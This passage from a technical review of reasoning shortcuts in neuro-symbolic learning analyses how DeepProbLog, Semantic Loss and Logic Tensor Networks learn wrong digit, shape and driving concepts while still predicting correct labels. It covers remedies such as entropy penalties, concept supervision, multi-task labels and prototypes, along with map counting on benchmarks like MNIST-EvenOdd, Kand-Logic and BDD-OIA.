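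| Reconstruction + entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction + supervision | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy + supervision | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Marconato and colleagues treat a concept F1 below about 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut. By that standard, three of the 21 combinations of remedy and method succeeded. DeepProbLog succeeded with all three remedies together, and Logic Tensor Networks with two combinations of remedies. All three successes used both entropy and supervision, so no remedy worked on its own.

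Reconstruction alone did not improve digit predictions, and it lowered label scores by about 5 points for DeepProbLog and about 22 points for Logic Tensor Networks. According to the appendix, the reconstruction penalty interfered with the original training objective of both methods in all runs.

The entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's label score from 85.1 to 98.1 but left its digit score at 0.1. A model that had learned the full swap would get these scores, but so would one that had learned any of the other 24 maps that get every digit wrong. For Logic Tensor Networks, the penalty raised the concept score to 53.9 with very little variation between runs, and the run with the best labels got many of the digits right. With reconstruction added, the run with the best labels got all the odd digits right and used a shortcut for the even ones, which is one of the ten half-right maps from the enumeration.

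The data do not favour the correct concepts over the full swap, so these partial successes need another explanation. The most likely one is the fuzzy logic, which may favour some of the 36 maps while the model's concept predictions are still uncertain.

Semantic Loss kept its label score above 99 in every row while its concept score ranged from 0.1 to 61.5, so its label score can't be used to judge its concepts. Marconato and colleagues suspect the extra network is responsible, because it can learn to turn almost any consistent set of names into the right label. With supervision alone, the run with the best labels recognised fours and nines but got other digits wrong. Two correct digits out of ten would give a concept F1 of about 20, close to the 21.5 in the table. With reconstruction added, the model in the corresponding run failed on four digits, and six correct digits would give about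 60.

### One solution on paper, many in practice

The supervision row is the most informative one in the table. With fours and nines annotated, exactly one map fits both the labels and the annotations. The concepts are therefore identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that any model with a perfect fit has found the true digits. Yet DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.1 and Logic Tensor Networks had 0.2.

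Identifiability describes the best possible fit and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the DeepProbLog run with the best labels, the model failed even on the fours and nines, the digits it had annotations for. A model at the optimum would get those right, so this was a failure of optimisation. The Semantic Loss models did learn the annotated digits, but they had not reached the optimum either. If 4 and 9 are right and some other digit is wrong, the digits in at least one training pair can't add up to the label, so these models must still have been incurring a penalty for breaking the rule.

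Training may get stuck because correcting one digit makes the sums that contain it wrong, though this is inferred from the algebra and has not been tested on these models. Suppose a model has settled on the three-name map, in which a four is 7, a six is 3 and an eight is 5. If the model corrects only the four to its annotated value of 4, then 4 + 6 becomes 4 + 3 and 4 + 8 becomes 4 + 5, and both sums are wrong. Fours appear in a quarter of the training pairs. To keep the sums right, the model would have to change the values of all five even digits at once.

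A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let q be the probability that the extractor assigns to the name 4 for an image of a four, with 1 − q left on the old name 7 and all other digits unchanged. The sum is right with probability 1 − q. If η is the weight of the annotation relative to the label, the loss for this image in DeepProbLog is

−log(1 − q) − η log q

which is smallest at q = η / (1 + η). With a weight of 0.1, q is about 9 per cent, so the model still reports 7. Only a weight above 1 makes 4 the more probable name.

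The other even digits don't help as long as q is below one half. Renaming a six from 3 to 6 gives the correct sum with a four only if the four has also changed its name, which is the less likely case. The sum 0 + 6 = 6 also favors keeping the name 3 for the six. A model can therefore stay near the three-name map even though a perfect solution exists.

The way Marconato and colleagues chose the weights may have made this worse. They tried a range of settings, first selected those with the best label F1 on validation data, as is common in the field, and only then checked how far the remedy's own loss had fallen. In a model that is stuck, a heavier annotation weight lowers the label score, so this procedure tends to favour light weights. For Logic Tensor Networks, concept supervision interfered with the labels so much that the researchers settled on a weight of 0.01. In the rough calculation,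 that leaves a probability of about 1 per cent on the right name, so it would be surprising if supervision had worked.

This makes it less clear from the table that annotating two digits is useless on its own. In the experiment, the annotation failed with weights chosen for label accuracy. A heavier weight, or annotations introduced before the model's names for the digits had become fixed, might have done better.

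The results for the combined methods support the same conclusion. Supervision alone leaves only one map, so the entropy penalty has no wrong maps to remove. Adding the penalty still raised the concept score from 0.1 to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and from 0.2 to 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks. If the penalty can't change which solution is best, it must have affected which one training reached.

The two remedies seem to solve different problems. The entropy penalty discourages the three-name map and pushes the model towards ten names, where the truth and the full swap are the main candidates. The annotations then only need to separate those two, which is easier than pulling a model out of a collapse. This would also explain why neither remedy worked alone, because the entropy penalty cannot rule out the swap and supervision was too weak to undo the collapse. Reconstruction should in principle be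 able to replace the entropy penalty, since it also penalises shared names, but with supervision it brought DeepProbLog only to 1.9 and Logic Tensor Networks to 0.2. Training a decoder is much harder than applying a penalty on how often each name occurs, and the style variables let the decoder reconstruct the input without relying on the concepts.

The weight on the annotations is a confounder here too. The appendix gives it as 0.01 for the two Logic Tensor Network rows where supervision failed, supervision alone and supervision with reconstruction. For combined remedies, Marconato and colleagues kept the relative strengths from the separate tests and searched only for the best overall strength, so the effective weight of the annotations could change from row to row. If the two successful rows used a heavier weight, part of their success may come from that rather than from the entropy penalty.

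The successful combinations were not equally reliable. DeepProbLog with entropy and supervision varied by 6.3 points between runs. In the run with the best labels, the model recognised almost every digit except 7, while in some other runs it recovered all ten. A model that gets nine digits right can't have learned one of the 36 maps, because misreading 7 gives the wrong sum for 3 + 7. It has not finished fitting the labels, which is consistent with its label score of 91.9. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their 2026 overview that combining several remedies can produce loss functions that are hard to optimise and need careful tuning.

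Later work has tried to get more out of a few annotations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used the original code to compare the same remedies with a prototype-based method on MNIST-EvenOdd. It measured concept accuracy instead of concept F1 and reached the same conclusions about the older remedies. A prototype is the average position of a few labelled examples in the network's internal representation, and the model labels a new digit by its nearest prototype. If images of the same digit form a separate cluster, one labelled example is enough to label the whole cluster, and the 2026 overview reports a guarantee that this removes as many deterministic shortcuts as full concept supervision.

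The guarantee assumes at least one labelled example for every concept, which in this task means all ten digits, whereas the equations need only two. *Right for the Right Reasons* therefore also varied the number of digits with no labelled example. For those digits, the prototypes don't directly link images to labels, so the model has to infer the labels from the sums.

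## Sums with products: what extra information removes the wrong mappings

Adding a second label to the same images, like annotating digits, gives a model more information. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried this with MNIST-AddMul, a task small enough to solve on paper. Its 1,680 training examples contain only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The label is the sum, the product or both. As in the even-odd task, all the models were disentangled.

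### Two maps for the sums, twenty for the products

With a shared extractor, the sums give three equations:

α(0) + α(1) = 1
α(0) + α(2) = 2
α(1) + α(3) = 4

The first equation allows α(0) to be 0 or 1, and the other digits follow from that choice. The products give three more:

α(0) × α(1) = 0
α(0) × α(2) = 0
α(1) × α(3) = 3

Two digits multiply to 3 only if one is 1 and the other is 3, so α either maps 1 and 3 to themselves or swaps them. In both cases α(1) isn't zero, so α(0) must be. Then α(2) can be any digit, because zero times anything is zero.

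| Maps that fit | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sums, shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Products, 1 and 3 keep their names | 0 | 1 | anything | 3 |
| Products, 1 and 3 trade names | 0 | 3 | anything | 1 |

A two can have any of ten names, so 2 × 10 = 20 maps fit the products. The paper's appendix counts 2 × 4 = 8, as if only the names 0 to 3 were available, but the extractor it describes has ten outputs. The products allow many more wrong maps than the sums, but all of those maps get the zeros right, while the one shortcut for the sums gets every digit wrong.

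Only the identity mapping fits both the sums and the products. The shortcut that fits the sums turns 1 × 3 into 0 × 4, which gives 0 instead of 3.

### Training on several tasks at once

Multi-task training uses one extractor for several rules and minimises the average of their losses. Marconato and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to training on a single task whose rule is all the separate rules joined by "and". With β_t for the rule of task t, the number of maps that fit is

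N = Σ_α 1{β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every task t and every g in the support}

A further task can only remove maps from this count, and combining sums with products is especially effective. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of z² − sz + p = 0, so the two labels together determine both digits, though not which is which. A shared extractor can then go wrong only by swapping the two names within a pair. A digit with two different partners can't be swapped, because it would have to take both partners' names at once. In MNIST-AddMul, 0 is paired with both 1 and 2, so it keeps its name, and then so do all the other digits.

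The same argument applies to MNIST-EvenOdd, where 6 appears with both 0 and 4, and 1 appears with both 5 and 9. The remaining digits on each side follow from these. Product labels for the same 16 pairs would remove all 35 wrong maps without any new images, though the 2023 experiments did not include such labels.

This also makes the result less impressive than it first looks, because supplying both the sum and the product is almost the same as giving the model the digits.

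### What the models learned

The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Two maps fit the sums equally well, but none of the 30 runs seems to have found the right one. The wrong map needs only three names because it calls both zeros and twos 1. The runs may therefore show the same preference for few names as in the even-odd task. The label scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are close to two thirds, which suggests that they got two of the three sums right but never completed the shortcut by giving threes the name 4.

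With products, the results differed by method. The DeepProbLog run with the most accurate label predictions got every product right but recognised only the zeros, so the model must have swapped 1 and 3. The concept score varied by only 0.2 points between runs, so the other nine runs probably did the same. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks did better on ones and threes, but in their runs with the most accurate label predictions, neither recognised a single 2. The product labels contained nothing that could have taught them to do so. Three correct digits out of four would give a concept F1 of about 75, close to the scores in the table.

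Training with both labels brought every method above 98. In the even-odd task, supervising 4 and 9 also left only one possible mapping, but training mostly failed to find it. One difference is that every example in MNIST-AddMul has the second label, which counts as much as the first, whereas the weight on the even-odd annotations was sometimes as low as 0.01. MNIST-AddMul also has only four digits to learn, so it's hard to tell how well adding a second label would work on a larger task.

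### Second tasks that don't help enough

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives an example of a weaker second task. The training set has two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and an extra label indicates whether the first digit is larger than the second. This removes some wrong maps but not all. For example, turning 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 4, 3 and 6 respectively still gives sums of 9 and 5 and leaves both comparisons unchanged.

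The overview then mistakenly claims that adding products instead would leave only the identity. Each digit here is paired with at most one other, so a mapping can swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both without changing any sum or product. Four mappings therefore fit, including the identity. Using all three labels would leave only the identity, because either swap reverses the comparison.

In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues gave models eight digits at a time and two yes-or-no labels. One label was whether the first two digits had the same sum as the next two, and the other was whether the fifth and sixth had the same product as the last two. DeepProbLog reached a label accuracy of 80 per cent but a concept F1 of only 3. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, such as calling every digit a 4, which makes both equations true. But that mapping gives the wrong answer whenever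 an equation is false.

If every combination occurs, a shared extractor has no shortcut with sums and products. Equalities such as 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 force the ten names to be evenly spaced, so the digits either keep their names or are reversed, from 9 to 0. The products rule out the reversal, because 0 × 1 = 0 × 2 but 9 × 8 ≠ 9 × 7. The models had 1,000 training examples and got a fifth of the labels wrong, so they look more like models that never fitted the task than models that found a shortcut. A yes-or-no answer also gives much less information than a number.

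### Which extra pair repairs the even-odd task?

New combinations can rule out wrong mappings, as new labels can. Each of the 36 maps that fit MNIST-EvenOdd adds p to the small even digits and subtracts p from the large ones, and does the same to the odd digits with q. Both p and q are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the correct map has p = q = 0.

Suppose the training set also contained the pair 0 and 1. Both digits are small, so the equation is

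(0 + p) + (1 + q) = 1

and p + q = 0. Neither amount can be negative, so both are zero and only the correct map is left. Now take 6 and 1 instead:

(6 − p) + (1 + q) = 7

This requires only that p = q, and six maps remain, including the full swap of even and odd digits.

Ignoring order, the training set lacks 47 of the 55 possible pairs. They fall into four groups:

| Extra pair | Example | Number of such pairs | Maps left |
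|---|---|---|---|
| One even and one odd digit, both small or both large | 0 and 1 | 12 | 1 |
| One even and one odd digit, one small and one large | 6 and 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Both even or both odd, both small or both large | 7 and 7 | 18 | 6 |
| Both even or both odd, one small and one large | 0 and 8 | 4 | 36 |

Adding a missing pair to MNIST-EvenOdd at random would rule out every wrong map about one time in four. Covering many more pairs doesn't necessarily help: a training set with every combination of a small and a large digit would include 50 of the 100 ordered pairs, compared with 16 in MNIST-EvenOdd, and six maps would still fit. Adding (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the original 16 would leave only the correct map.

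Sometimes one extra pair can't rule out all the wrong maps. In the overview's example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, 60 maps initially fit. Marconato and colleagues add 5 + 5 = 10, which fixes 5 and therefore 4, leaving six maps. They then add 5 + 3 = 8, which fixes 3 and therefore 2.

### Counting the maps before training

It would be useful to know this before training. He and Li (2025), summarised in the 2026 overview, proved that a neuro-symbolic task is learnable if and only if its constraints have exactly one solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree.

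The countrss program in rsbench counts the maps that fit. It represents each candidate map as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true value and a column for each name. The table has 100 entries for the even-odd task. Logical conditions require every digit to have exactly one name and every training combination to produce the right label. For the pair 0 and 6, the two names must form one of the seven ordered pairs of digits that add up to 6. Each table that meets all the conditions is one map that fits, so N is the number of solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists call this problem model counting, and countrss can use existing solvers for it. For larger tasks it uses an approximate counter, which stays within a chosen margin of error with a chosen probability.

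Bortolotti and colleagues tried it on two rules for three bits, AND (all three are 1) and parity. Their version of the count also allows the model to mix up the order of the bits.

| Training data | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 or 336 | 192 |

There are 3! = 6 orders and four maps for each bit, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. The 24 for parity comes from multiplying the four ways of flipping bits, counted earlier, by the six orders. For AND, the count depends on the label of the single example. If the label is 1, all three bits must be ones, and only 48 maps fit. If it is 0, the model only has to avoid reporting three ones, and 336 maps fit.

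### Is there any shortcut at all?

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Akihiro Takemura and colleagues ask a simpler question, which is whether any wrong mapping fits. They treat the names as unknowns in a constraint satisfaction problem, like the empty cells of a sudoku, and look for a second solution. The search can stop as soon as it finds one.

The paper examines the discrimination property as an obvious candidate for a quick test to replace a search. Constraints have this property if swapping any two names in any map that fits always produces a map that doesn't fit. The theory assumes that there are as many names as digits and that each map uses every name once.

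The property is necessary. If the true map is the only one that fits, exchanging two of its names produces a different map, which therefore can't fit. But it isn't sufficient, as an example with three symbols and the names 0, 1 and 2 shows. The constraints are

α(1) = α(0) + 1 and α(2) = α(1) + 1

where counting wraps round, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The symbols can have the names 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. Exchanging two names in any of these reverses the direction of counting and breaks a constraint. The property holds, and yet there are two shortcuts.

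MNIST-EvenOdd is another counterexample because it passes the test but still has a shortcut. If every digit needs its own name, only the correct mapping and the full swap fit. These two mappings disagree on all ten digits, and exchanging two names changes only two digits, so no single exchange turns one mapping into the other.

Checking that the constraints connect all the digits isn't enough to rule out wrong mappings either. They are all connected in the three-symbol example, and the pair 6 and 1 connects the even digits to the odd ones but still leaves six maps.

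So in general there is no way round the search, and Takemura and colleagues proved how hard it can be:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong map that fits is quick to verify, but confirming that none exists can take exponentially long with any known method.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
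- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. A repair here means fixing some symbols to their true names, chosen from a list of groups that can be fixed together.

These are worst cases, and digit tasks are much easier. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard solver ran in about a third of a second and found 35 wrong maps, or one if every digit needs its own name. Both counts agree with the equations. The paper's repair procedure repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one digit that the shortcut gets wrong. It needed two digits, because fixing a single digit determines only p or only q and leaves six maps. With an extra pair such as 0 and 1, one label is enough because the true map lies at the edge of the range, where p and q can't go any lower.

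### What the repairs cost

This method needs a second task and labels for it. For digits, one line of code provides both. For the car from the first example, the second task could be the ambulance's decision in an emergency, which depends on pedestrians but not on red lights. Those labels would force the model to detect pedestrians, even if the camera never recorded a pedestrian without a red light. But someone would have to decide for every frame whether an ambulance could drive on, which amounts to annotating pedestrians. The 2026 overview also warns that it may not be obvious how to design a natural task that is guaranteed to remove every shortcut.

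An extra pair needs no new kind of label, but it has to be obtainable. It is easy to put a picture of a 0 next to a picture of a 1, while a scene with a pedestrian in front of a moving car and no red light is harder to collect, which may be why that combination is missing.

The checks take little compute, but they can miss shortcuts. According to the overview, countrss assumes a disentangled extractor, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. Requiring every digit to have its own name is riskier. MNIST-Half, a sum task with the digits 0 to 4, has no shortcut under that requirement but two without it, one of which gives 2 and 4 the same name. The even-odd models used only three names for ten digits, so we can't assume that a network will give each digit its own name.

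Both checks also need the correct rule and a list of the concept combinations in the training data. The designer of a digit task has that list, but making one for photographs requires concept annotations, which are usually missing. If the list omits some combinations, a finding of no shortcuts still holds, because adding combinations can only remove maps. However, the check can miss shortcuts if the list includes combinations that never occur in the data. For example, if an engineer wrongly assumed that the car's camera had recorded pedestrians without red lights, the check would find no shortcut for a disentangled extractor, even though the pedestrian detector could still always stay off.

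## Coloured shapes: separate objects, confused attributes

In the digit tasks, each object has one property that the model must name. When objects have both a colour and a shape, a model can also confuse the two, reporting an object's shape as its colour and vice versa. A shared extractor doesn't prevent this, because both properties appear in the same piece of the image.

### A rule that treats colour and shape alike

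Suppose an image contains two objects, each red or blue and each a square or a circle. The label is "match" if the objects share a colour or a shape, and "no match" otherwise. The four kinds of object form 16 ordered pairs, of which 12 match.

An extractor that processes the whole image can assign any matching pair to any other matching pair, and likewise for the rest. That gives 12¹² × 4⁴, or about 2.3 quadrillion, maps that fit. Some of them attribute the left object's colour to the right object. A shared extractor can't do that, and it has only 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. But this is one of them:

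| Object | Reported as |
|---|---|
| Red square | Red square |
| Red circle | Blue square |
| Blue square | Red circle |
| Blue circle | Blue circle |

The model predicts "red" for every square and "blue" for every circle, and it predicts "square" for every red object and "circle" for every blue one. Objects of the same colour therefore get the same shape name, and objects of the same shape get the same colour name. Sharing either name is enough for a match, so all 16 labels are still correct.

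Only two pairings don't match: a red square with a blue circle, and a red circle with a blue square. A map that fits must send each of these to a pairing that doesn't match, and every other pairing to one that does. Eight of the 256 maps do this. They swap red with blue, squares with circles, or colour with shape, in any combination, including no swap at all (the identity), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The support is already complete, so more images would not rule out any of these maps.

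Strict disentanglement would remove four of the eight, because the colour concept could then depend only on colour and the shape concept only on shape. Three shortcuts would remain, such as calling every red object blue and every blue object red, which never changes whether two objects have the same colour.

It is hard to build an extractor that separates colour from shape. An engineer can give it one branch for each, but both branches receive the same picture of the object, so nothing stops the "colour" branch from learning shapes.

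### Kand-Logic: nine objects in three pictures

rsbench contains a larger task of this kind, Kand-Logic, whose images resemble Wassily Kandinsky's paintings. Each input consists of three small pictures with three objects each. The objects are squares, triangles or circles in red, yellow or blue. Within a picture, the three colours can be all the same, all different, or two alike and one different, and so can the three shapes. The label is positive if all three pictures have the same colour pattern or all three have the same shape pattern. Three red objects, then three blue ones, then three yellow ones make a positive example whatever their shapes.

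Here too, renaming the colours, renaming the shapes or exchanging the two attributes changes no label. There are 3! = 6 ways to rename the colours, 6 to rename the shapes and 2 to assign the attributes, so at least 72 maps of a shared extractor fit the labels. Strict disentanglement still leaves at least 36. The same 72 maps would remain even if the training set covered all 9⁹ (about 387 million) ways to fill the nine positions, instead of the 4,000 examples in the ready-made set.

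Bortolotti and colleagues gave DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a concept bottleneck model one object at a time. They gave the full input to an ordinary neural network and to one built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. These two networks have no named concepts, so the researchers used linear classifiers to look for colours and shapes in the networks' internal activations. They warn that this method can be unreliable. The scores are averages over ten runs.

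| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 36 | 59 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary network | 72 | 33 | 0.17 |
| CLIP-based network | 99 | 32 | 0.00 |

With three colours and three shapes, guessing gives a concept F1 of about 33. Neither neuro-symbolic predictor did noticeably better. The bottleneck model did, but it had a few annotations for red, squares and circles.

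Collapse is the share of names left unused, here out of the nine combinations of colour and shape. DeepProbLog used about three of them. A map with three names cannot fit every label, because it either merges two kinds of object that differ in both attributes or ignores one attribute altogether. DeepProbLog's label score of 87 therefore partly reflects poor fit, not only shortcuts in the strict sense.

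Logic Tensor Networks used all nine names and still scored close to chance. The listed settings include an entropy penalty for this method but not for DeepProbLog, which probably explains the difference in collapse. All 72 maps use every name, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them over the others, just as it couldn't rule out the full swap in the even-odd task.

### CLE4EVR: objects that never share a scene

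CLE4EVR, also in rsbench, uses rendered three-dimensional scenes. Each object has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and objects also vary in size and material. By default, a scene is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. Users can configure the scene generator to decide which combinations the training set contains.

Bortolotti and colleagues write that when all colours and shapes occur, the only shortcuts are ones that attribute one object's properties to another. That can't be right for the default rule, which depends only on whether properties are equal, so swapping red and blue throughout leaves every label unchanged. Even with a strictly disentangled shared extractor, 10! × 10! maps (about 13 trillion) fit the labels.

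When some combinations are missing from the training set, maps that merge objects can also fit the labels. If pink rings and grey spheres never appear in the same scene, a model can give both the same name without getting a training label wrong. Strict disentanglement helps, because a strictly disentangled model can merge those two kinds only by merging pink with grey and rings with spheres, which gives pink rings, grey rings, pink spheres and grey spheres the same name. This fits the training labels only if the training set lacks all six pairings of those four kinds, except in scenes that are positive anyway.

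### Prototypes as anchors

No amount of label data rules out the renamings in either task, so some concept annotations are necessary. Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia designed the prototype method in *Right for the Right Reasons* to need very few.

For Kand-Logic, an object detector first cuts out the nine objects. Two networks, one for colour and one for shape, then turn each cut-out into a point z in a space with 1,024 dimensions. The prototype for red, v_red, is the average position of labelled red objects in the colour network's space. The probability of a name falls with the squared distance to its prototype:

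p(red | x) = exp(−‖z − v_red‖²) / Σ_c exp(−‖z − v_c‖²)

where the sum runs over the three colours. Training has two goals. Labelled objects held out from the averages should end up nearest to the right prototype, and the concepts for the unlabelled examples should give the right labels under the rule.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain the benefit through the gradient, the direction in which training moves z. If y_c is the probability of name c and L the loss from the rule, the gradient is

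∇L = 2 Σ_c (∂L/∂y_c) · y_c · (v_c − v̄)

where v̄ is the average of the prototypes weighted by their current probabilities. Because of the factor y_c, the rule affects an object mainly through the prototypes it is already close to. They argue that ordinary networks lack this property.

But a softmax layer, the usual last layer of a classifier, has the same gradient up to the factor 2, with its weight vectors in place of the prototypes. When the squared distance is expanded, the term ‖z‖² is the same for every name and cancels, which leaves a softmax layer with weights 2v_c and biases −‖v_c‖². The difference is that training can move an ordinary layer's vector for "red" to wherever the blue objects are, while the prototype for "red" stays at the average of the labelled red objects, however the network changes.

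The paper's guarantee relies on the same assumptions as the earlier count of maps, and also assumes that the concepts form separable clusters. All red objects must have the same nearest prototype, and objects of different colours must have different ones. The nearest prototype may still be the wrong one. For example, every red object may be nearest to "blue". Labelling one red object then corrects the whole cluster, so the only remaining maps fit the labels and correctly name every concept that has a labelled example. If all three colours and all three shapes have labelled examples, only the identity map remains.

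The guarantee depends heavily on the cluster assumption. A "shape" network that has learned colours would group red squares with red circles, which violates the assumption. The guarantee therefore applies to a network that has already sorted the objects correctly and whose groups only have to be named. Whether training produces such a network is an empirical question.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with one labelled image per digit reached a concept F1 of 96 with DeepProbLog, 98 with Semantic Loss and 95 with Logic Tensor Networks, with no collapse. Ordinary extractors pre-trained on the same digits plus many altered copies reached only 55, 42 and 39, respectively. Repeating the pre-training before every pass through the data raised Semantic Loss to 94 but left Logic Tensor Networks at only 19, so prototypes were the most consistent way to use the labelled digits, though not the only one.

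### One object at a time, or one attribute at a time

On Kand-Logic, Andolfi and Giunchiglia distinguish two forms of disentanglement. Input disentanglement means processing one object at a time, and predicate disentanglement adds a separate branch for each attribute. All the models in the following table have input disentanglement, and those labelled "two branches" also have predicate disentanglement. The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1.

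| Set-up | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch, no labelled objects | 37 / 26 | 33 / 22 | 36 / 32 |
| Two branches, no labelled objects | 33 / 25 | 33 / 20 | 34 / 22 |
| One branch, pre-trained on labelled objects | 44 / 58 | 43 / 57 | 43 / 56 |
| Two branches, pre-trained on labelled objects | 80 / 91 | 76 / 90 | 74 / 90 |
| Two branches, prototypes | 99 / 94 | 88 / 92 | 78 / 90 |

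Without labelled objects, the second branch didn't help, and it increased collapse for all three methods. With pre-training, it raised concept F1 by more than 30 points. One would expect this if both branches receive the same picture, because the architecture allows two separate concepts but only annotations determine which branch learns which concept.

The first two rows are weak evidence about shortcuts because those models had barely learned the task. They got about 50 per cent of the labels right, and a model that always gives the same answer has a label F1 of 33 on balanced data. DeepProbLog had reached 87 in the rsbench experiments, where training ran for up to 40 passes through the data instead of ten. It remains unclear whether a second branch changes anything in an unannotated model that fits the labels, although the count of 72 maps gives little reason to expect it.

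Prototypes added at most 3 points of concept F1 to the two-branch models, so most of the improvement in concepts on this task came from combining labelled objects with separate branches. But the prototype models needed only the nine labelled objects, without the 163 altered copies per combination of colour and shape that the pre-trained models received. Prototypes had a clearer advantage in label F1, which rose from 80 to 99 for DeepProbLog. Continued access to the labelled objects probably doesn't explain this rise, because label F1 fell to between 33 and 50 when the pre-trained two-branch models kept training on them alongside the rule. The experiments include no prototype model with a single branch, so they don't show how prototypes would do with input disentanglement alone.

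DeepProbLog's last result combines 94 per cent concept accuracy with 99 per cent label accuracy, which would be very unlikely if its concept errors were random. Each input has 18 attributes, so if the model misclassified 6 per cent of them at random, it would get all 18 right in only a third of the inputs. Most of its errors must therefore be ones that don't affect the rule. Perhaps the detector sometimes lists the objects in a different order from the annotations, which would lower the concept score but not the label score. In that case, the concepts are more accurate than the 94 per cent score suggests.

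Andolfi and Giunchiglia also left some names without any labelled example, placing the missing prototype at random near the average of the others.

| Names without a labelled example | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| 1 of 6 | 65 | 73 | 64 |
| 2 of 6 | 42 | 55 | 41 |

In theory, the missing names should follow by elimination. If each colour needs its own name and red and blue are fixed, the third must be yellow. But a model that recognised every labelled name and never used the unlabelled ones would have a concept F1 of about 77 with one name missing and 53 with two. The measured scores are mostly below these values, so the one-name-per-colour rule seems to have contributed little to finding the missing names. As with the annotated fours and nines, training did not reliably find the solution, even though it was unique in theory.

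### The overview's verdict

In their comparison of remedies, Marconato and colleagues list disentanglement as guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts but not to prevent them on the Kandinsky task. A reduction from quadrillions of maps to eight still leaves seven shortcuts. They define disentanglement only as processing independent objects separately, which they say stops a model from confusing one object's concepts with another's. It doesn't stop the model from confusing colour with shape, because both belong to the same object.

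The comparison uses question marks to show that the effect of disentanglement is untested on digit addition, the CLEVR-style task and driving scenes. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiments, which tested disentanglement on digit addition. For the CLEVR-style task the gap is real, as rsbench came with no scores for CLE4EVR. Marconato and colleagues also credit prototypes with preventing all shortcuts on both the Kandinsky and the CLEVR-style tasks, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia did not test the CLEVR-style task. They tested Kandinsky, digits and driving scenes, and prototypes helped much less on the last two.

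## Driving scenes: correct actions from wrong concepts

The digit and shape tasks are artificial, and their designers know every combination of concepts in them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam frames, to test whether shortcuts also appear in real data. DeepProbLog predicted the possible actions about as well as a rival model, but it predicted the concepts much less well. This result is harder to interpret than the digit results, partly because the dataset's annotations often contradict the rule.

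### Frames, reasons and actions

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the dataset from BDD100K, a larger collection of driving videos. Most driving involves few decisions, so they kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. That left 22,924 five-second clips. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and chose from a list of 21 explanations, which are the concepts.

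A concept here is a reason for or against an action, not just an object in the picture. Each frame shows eight pedestrians on average, but annotators cited a pedestrian as a reason to stop in fewer than one frame in ten.

The 2023 rule for turning left uses six of the concepts:

turn left = (left-turn lane OR light allows it OR front car turning left) AND NOT (no lane OR obstacle OR solid line)

The rule for turning right is the same, with left and right swapped. Moving forward requires a green light, moving traffic to follow, or a clear road. The reasons to stop are a red light, a traffic sign, or an obstacle (a car, person, rider, or something else). The rules also forbid predicting "stop" and "move forward" together.

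How often each concept occurs is surprisingly hard to establish. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the same 21 counts as the dataset's own paper, in the same order, but under different names. Some examples:

| Count | Name in 2020 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,805 | Traffic light is green | Follow traffic |
| 6,081 | On the right-turn lane | Obstacles on the right lane |
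| 5,381 | Traffic light | Obstacle: car |
| 5,255 | Obstacle: rider | Traffic light |
| 233 | Obstacle: car | Obstacle: rider |
| 150 | No lane on the left | Front car turning left |

The 2026 names are more believable, because it would be odd if riders blocked the road over 20 times as often as cars. In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates and faulty images, which left about half the frames. Their counts of 3,107 obstacles on the right and 452 right-turn lanes are close to half the 2026 figures of 6,081 and 885. The 2023 paper copied the 2020 table. If the 2023 code also followed that order, some rules were applied to the wrong annotations, but we can't tell from the tables alone whether it did.

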